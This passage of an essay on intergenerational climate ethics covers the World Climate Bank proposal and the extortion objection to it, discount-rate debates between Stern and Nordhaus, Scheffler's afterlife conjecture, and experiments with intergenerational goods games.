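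Broome and Foley propose a World Climate Bank that would issue very long-term bonds. The sale would push up interest rates and draw money away from conventional investment. The bank would spend the proceeds on clean energy and on compensating those who lose from the change, including the owners of fossil-fuel reserves. Broome and Foley point out that both sides of every loan are alive at the same time, so this isn't literally borrowing from the future, as people sometimes call it. When the debt falls due, future governments will repay future bondholders. The fall in conventional investment is what moves resources toward the present. Broome and Foley also admit that in bond markets fifty years counts as long-term, whereas climate change unfolds over two to four centuries, so the bank would need a dependable income, for instance from carbon taxes.

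How much this can achieve depends on why people invest. If we build roads partly as gifts to posterity, we can give mitigation instead without being worse off ourselves. Maltais (2015), in *Making Our Children Pay for Mitigation*, thinks that most investment aims at returns for the living and benefits posterity only as a by-product, so diverting it to mitigation would be a loss to the living. He imagines workers who already pay 5 percent of their earnings into a pension scheme and now put another 1 percent into mitigation. An extra 1 percent from their children would not make up for this, because the economy would have grown more slowly and the workers would have had to wait for their money. They would also want something in return for giving up cheap flights and meat.

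Victims who would benefit greatly if a polluter stopped may still be unable to pay him to stop. Maltais compares them to asthmatics in a room with a smoker. They would be much better off if he stopped, but they cannot pay him in avoided asthma attacks, and they may own nothing else that he wants. There is also a limit to how much governments can borrow. The combined deficits of the wealthy countries in the OECD came to about $2.1 trillion in 2013, while the International Energy Agency was calling for an additional $1 trillion a year of investment to limit warming to 2°C. A generation unwilling to make sacrifices would probably rather spend borrowed money on itself.

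Maltais adds that the pension version could unravel like the Canadian plan. At some point workers have to accept smaller pensions than they paid for, because they also get a better climate. But they will get that climate whether or not they pay, so they have a reason to contribute less. Earlier workers who foresee this have a reason to do the same.

Keeping the promise that nobody loses depends partly on how many later people there are. In a response to *A World Climate Bank*, Arrhenius points out that leaving later people the same total resources may not leave each of them as well off. A hundred units give ten people ten each, but twenty people only five each. Deciding whether one combination of resources and population is at least as good as another requires a moral judgment, which Arrhenius thinks Broome and Foley had hoped to avoid.

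### The charge of extortion

Gardiner objects that such a deal could be a form of extortion. In *The threat of intergenerational extortion* (2017), he argues that some existing climate proposals show the danger, and warns against buying off, or joining, an "intergenerational climate Mafia." The World Climate Bank seems to fit the description. We can damage the climate of future people, who cannot resist, and we would stop in exchange for some of what they would otherwise have inherited. They would end up better off than if we had carried on, but that is no defense, since a shopkeeper who pays a gangster not to burn down the shop is also better off than if it had burned.

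If later people have a right to a stable climate, we are charging them for something that is already theirs. Gardiner accepts that entitlements capture part of the problem but thinks this account is likely to be incomplete. He also wants to limit how far values such as welfare and distributive justice can justify these deals. One might argue, for instance, that later people will be richer than we are, so taking from them is a kind of redistribution. The article's subtitle describes this as the climate mafia "masquerading as an intergenerational Robin Hood." Corvino (2024), in *Carbon Pricing and Intergenerational Fairness*, takes the less sweeping view that whether climate bonds share the cost fairly depends on how governments calculate the carbon price and on the moral claims behind the calculation.

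Broome and Foley concede that the present generation has no right to compensation, and that if you harm someone every day until they pay you to stop, the injustice remains. They argue that decades of failed negotiations show that governments will not accept a sacrifice, and that an unjust bargain is better for later people than continued emissions. Gardiner gives a reason to distrust such pessimism. He writes that a generation that wants to pass on its costs "is likely to welcome any rationale that appears to justify its behavior." Maltais agrees that it is suspicious for people to cite an obstacle they are helping to create. But he argues that a generation is not a single agent that can simply decide to behave better, and that those trying to coordinate billions of people may reasonably consider second-best and third-best options.

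That answer has some force for a minister who wants stronger climate policy and cannot get it through parliament, but less for the voters and companies who are holding out for payment. Paying them is also risky in practice, because every later generation will have the same power to pollute and could demand its own payment. The shopkeeper can at least haggle or go to the police, but in the climate case the people who receive the money also set the price and sign the agreement on behalf of those who will pay.

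## Reasons to protect future people without repayment

If later people cannot repay us, and nothing we leave them can stand in for payment, a generation that cares only about its own members' lives has no self-interested reason to restrain itself. It could still have other reasons to do so, unless people have reason to do only what benefits them. That premise has nothing to do with time, and it would equally excuse a driver who leaves an injured stranger on a road in a country he will never visit again. MacLean evidently rejects it, since in the chapter he treats the principles requiring us to prevent the worst harms as easy to formulate.

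Someone could argue from a narrower premise, such as Gauthier's view that moral rules are limits everyone gains by accepting. We might then have no moral duties to people who can give us nothing. But we might also have none to animals, or to people too disabled to contribute anything, which many philosophers take as a reason to reject the theory.

The duty not to harm strangers seems to depend especially little on what they can do for us. Someone who expects a return for not poisoning a neighbor's well misunderstands why poisoning it is wrong. Oxford Martin School's *A legacy of dangers* (2011), the summary of a talk on climate change, notes that most discussions of justice between generations assume that we are benefiting later people. With climate change, we are harming them.

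The nonidentity problem makes it harder to call this harm. Hourdequin's *Intergenerational Ethics and Climate Change* lists it among the challenges for common moral theories. A major change in energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it will have changed who exists. People born into a hotter world could not have been born into a cooler one, and if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that we made them worse off. Many philosophers conclude that we can have reason to bring about better lives even when no particular person benefits. The problem doesn't apply to today's children, who already exist.

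### How much future losses should count

Economists usually express the weight of future losses through a social discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future costs and benefits when comparing policies. At a rate r, a loss of C in t years counts today as C/(1 + r)ᵗ. The standard formula for the rate comes from the work of Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher:

r = δ + ηg

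Here δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, or how much less a given amount of well-being counts for each year we wait for it, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Eta (η) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, the dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

Only δ gives well-being less weight because it comes later. *Discounting the Future and the Morality in Climate Change Economics* (2014) uses the biblical story of Esau, who sold his birthright for a meal of lentils, to illustrate what is wrong with this. Esau may have been imprudent, but he gave up something that belonged to him. When the loss falls on other people, preferring present goods is a form of partiality, like using public policy to favor the people one feels close to.

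The other term, ηg, can increase the weight given to later people's losses. Simpson (2024) notes in a review of a book on discounting that a future dollar might be worth more than one today if climate change impoverished our descendants. If δ is 0.1 percent, η is 1 and consumption falls by 1 percent a year, the discount rate is −0.9 percent, and a loss of 1,000,000 in a hundred years counts as about 2.5 million today.

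The choice of rate became a public dispute when Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006 and William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, criticized the result over the next two years. These are the numbers usually associated with each of them:

| | δ | η | g | r | 1,000,000 lost in 100 years counts today as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about 249,000 |
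| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about 4,700 |

The same loss counts for more than fifty times as much at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's. This figure is a little too high, because Nordhaus's rate falls as growth slows in his model, but the gap is still very large.

δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, so the disagreement is only partly about whether future people matter. With Stern's δ and Nordhaus's other numbers, the loss would still count for only about 18,000. Someone who gives later people's well-being almost the same weight as ours can therefore arrive at a high rate by expecting them to be much richer. But g is an average. A farmer in Bangladesh in 2100 may be poorer than most Americans are now, and other people's wealth is no reason to discount the farmer's losses.

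Nordhaus also defended the higher rate because it matched actual returns on investments. Simpson similarly teaches economics students that the discount rate is a price. Market returns are useful for deciding how to help future people, since investing money elsewhere might do them more good than building a solar farm. But these returns depend on what living people choose to save and spend, so they cannot determine how much weight we owe people who take no part in the market.

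MacLean prefers low discount rates, which van Basshuysen describes as siding with Stern. This preference fits the concern about the asymmetry, at least for δ, because future people cannot object if we decide to count their well-being for less.

Governments have used different discount rates. The British Treasury's 2022 guidance starts at 3.5 percent and lowers the rate in steps after thirty years, which would reduce the loss in the table to about 51,000. In 2023 the US government told its agencies to use 2 percent, which gives about 138,000. In 2025 the Trump administration restored older guidance with rates of 3 and 7 percent, which give about 52,000 and 1,200. Under that guidance, agencies may also test a lower rate when the effects fall on later generations.

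### Caring whether humanity continues

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that we depend on future people more than we realize. In one of his scenarios, you live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. In another, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody dies early but everyone has become infertile. Scheffler expects that people in either situation would lose interest in much of what they do now. Research on a cancer cure that is decades away would seem pointless, and even writing a novel might. His afterlife conjecture is that much of what we value now depends on our expecting humanity to continue after our deaths.

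Hiller (2023) explains in *Valuing the "Afterlife"* that Scheffler thinks we value the future more than the present, although our behavior suggests that we hardly value it at all. Part of Scheffler's case is that we carry on quite cheerfully knowing that everyone now alive will die, but would be horrified at the prospect of having no successors. The comparison isn't quite fair, since we have had our whole lives to get used to the first fact, while the second would be news to us.

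Even if the conjecture is true, people can want humanity to survive without being willing to make sacrifices for its welfare. A novelist may need to believe that there will be readers in 2150, but not that they will be as comfortable as today's readers. Humanity would survive most climate damage, though with more hunger and more dangerous summers, and the novelist could regret this without wanting to pay more for electricity. Scheffler's defenders can reply that many of the things we value require more than bare survival, such as laboratories for medical research and time for musicians to practice. The conjecture is therefore relevant to severe disasters, but it still offers little guidance on how much we should spend to prevent milder ones.

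According to the index of *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, MacLean discusses Scheffler and the eighteenth-century politician Edmund Burke near the end of the chapter. Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. Dees defends this idea in *A Partnership for the Ages*, arguing that we are obliged to leave the world a decent place and to respect the legacy of the past. Hourdequin suggests that seeing generations as potential rivals may encourage buck-passing on climate change, and that a sense of community across generations could reduce it.

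Such a partnership can explain why a person would restore a cathedral or protect a national park. It is less helpful when our emissions harm people in countries whose history we do not share. Its two obligations can also conflict, since people in a mining town may regard coal as part of the legacy they ought to respect.

### A game with future players

People may have good reasons to protect later generations and still not act on them. Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied this in *Cooperating with the future* (2014), using an "intergenerational goods game." Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If the group takes 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next group; otherwise, every later group gets nothing. Each group has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another. Players gain nothing by taking less, so a selfish player takes 20.

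Most players were not selfish. When each person decided alone how much to take, 68 percent took 10 or less. But of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group, only 4 survived the first, and none was left by the fourth. Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote on how much to take, with everyone receiving the middle of the five proposed amounts, and all 20 pools survived throughout.

The difference is partly arithmetic. If each player independently has a 68 percent chance of taking 10 or less, all five will do so about 15 percent of the time, but at least three will do so about 81 percent of the time. Voting also reassured people who would make a sacrifice only if it would not be wasted, and the share of players choosing 10 or less rose to 88 percent.

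Later experiments found much the same pattern. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) lowered the limit to 40 units. Groups preserved the pool 16.7 percent of the time without a vote and 87.5 percent with one. When players knew only that the limit was between 30 and 50, the figures were 23.1 and 84.6 percent.

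No world government can impose a binding vote on emissions, so Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, tested a remedy that needs no central authority. In their version, three people each received €10 and had to give up €15 between them for the next group to receive anything. Without punishment, 29 percent of sessions reached the second group and none reached the fourth. When players could pay €1 to take €3 from someone in their own group, 56 percent reached the second and 17 percent the fourth. More than 90 percent of the reasons players gave for punishing concerned fairness to later groups. So people alive now may still punish each other on behalf of future people, who cannot punish us, although in this experiment the cost of punishment canceled out the gains in total earnings.

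The main obstacle to protecting future people may be conflict among people alive at the same time. In *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) compared groups of three with single people who each decided for a whole generation. In the first generation, 97.8 percent of those deciding alone left enough for the shared pool to refill. In the groups of three, 69.9 percent of players took no more than half of their allowance, but one greedy player can exhaust the pool, so that was too few for it to last long. People who care about the future may still take too much if they expect others to do so.

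Such expectations can be too pessimistic. Hauser (2025), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an American study by Andre and colleagues in which participants gave an average of $225 from a $450 windfall to a charity fighting climate change. They thought 51 percent of the others were willing to fight climate change. The true figure was 62 percent, and learning this increased donations. Hauser also considers whether AI could help design institutions that encourage cooperation, but warns that its energy use could worsen climate change.

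In other recent experiments, Halali and Perez (2025), in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, found that many players would pay for a mechanism to commit later generations to cooperating too. Testori (2026), in *When money is not enough*, found that knowing about a future generation made sustainable outcomes more likely, while moderate payments alone did not. Combining the two worked best.

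These games are good evidence that many people will give something up for strangers who cannot repay them, but much weaker evidence of how much they would give up for people living in 2150. In Balmford and colleagues' experiment, the most anyone could earn from the pool was $1, and the "future generations" were other people recruited online. The players also started out equal, whereas real negotiations involve rich and poor countries with very different histories of emissions.

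The vote also bound everyone who could use the pool, while a real election binds only one country. When the vote bound just three of the five players, cooperation broke down. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5 percent of pools lasted fifteen generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound everyone. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol.

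### Political duties and personal ones

In 2019 MacLean gave politics a similar priority in an argument about individuals. He argued that almost everyone contributes to climate change and is therefore complicit in its harm. Complicity usually makes people accountable, meaning that they deserve blame or punishment or owe compensation. MacLean denies that individuals are accountable in these ways for climate change, and thinks their responsibility is political and collective. In his view, a decent person in a rich society that runs on carbon has no moral obligation to change the way she lives, but she has a strong duty to press her government for effective limits on emissions.

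The game offers some support for this. Taking only 10 units is a wasted sacrifice if the other players exhaust the pool, but voting for a binding limit might save it.

But the climate differs from the pool because each additional ton of carbon dioxide can add to the damage even after others have emitted too much. The philosopher John Nolt estimated in 2011 that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two future people. He reached this very rough figure by dividing the total expected harm among those responsible for it. If it is even close, though, cutting one's own emissions prevents some harm whatever the government does. A duty to campaign does not cancel the duty to avoid harming people, just as someone who campaigns for safer roads still shouldn't drive drunk. MacLean could reply that it is unfair to expect people to give up a normal life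 in a society built around fossil fuels. That seems right for a person who has no other way to get to work, but not for one who could easily skip a weekend flight.
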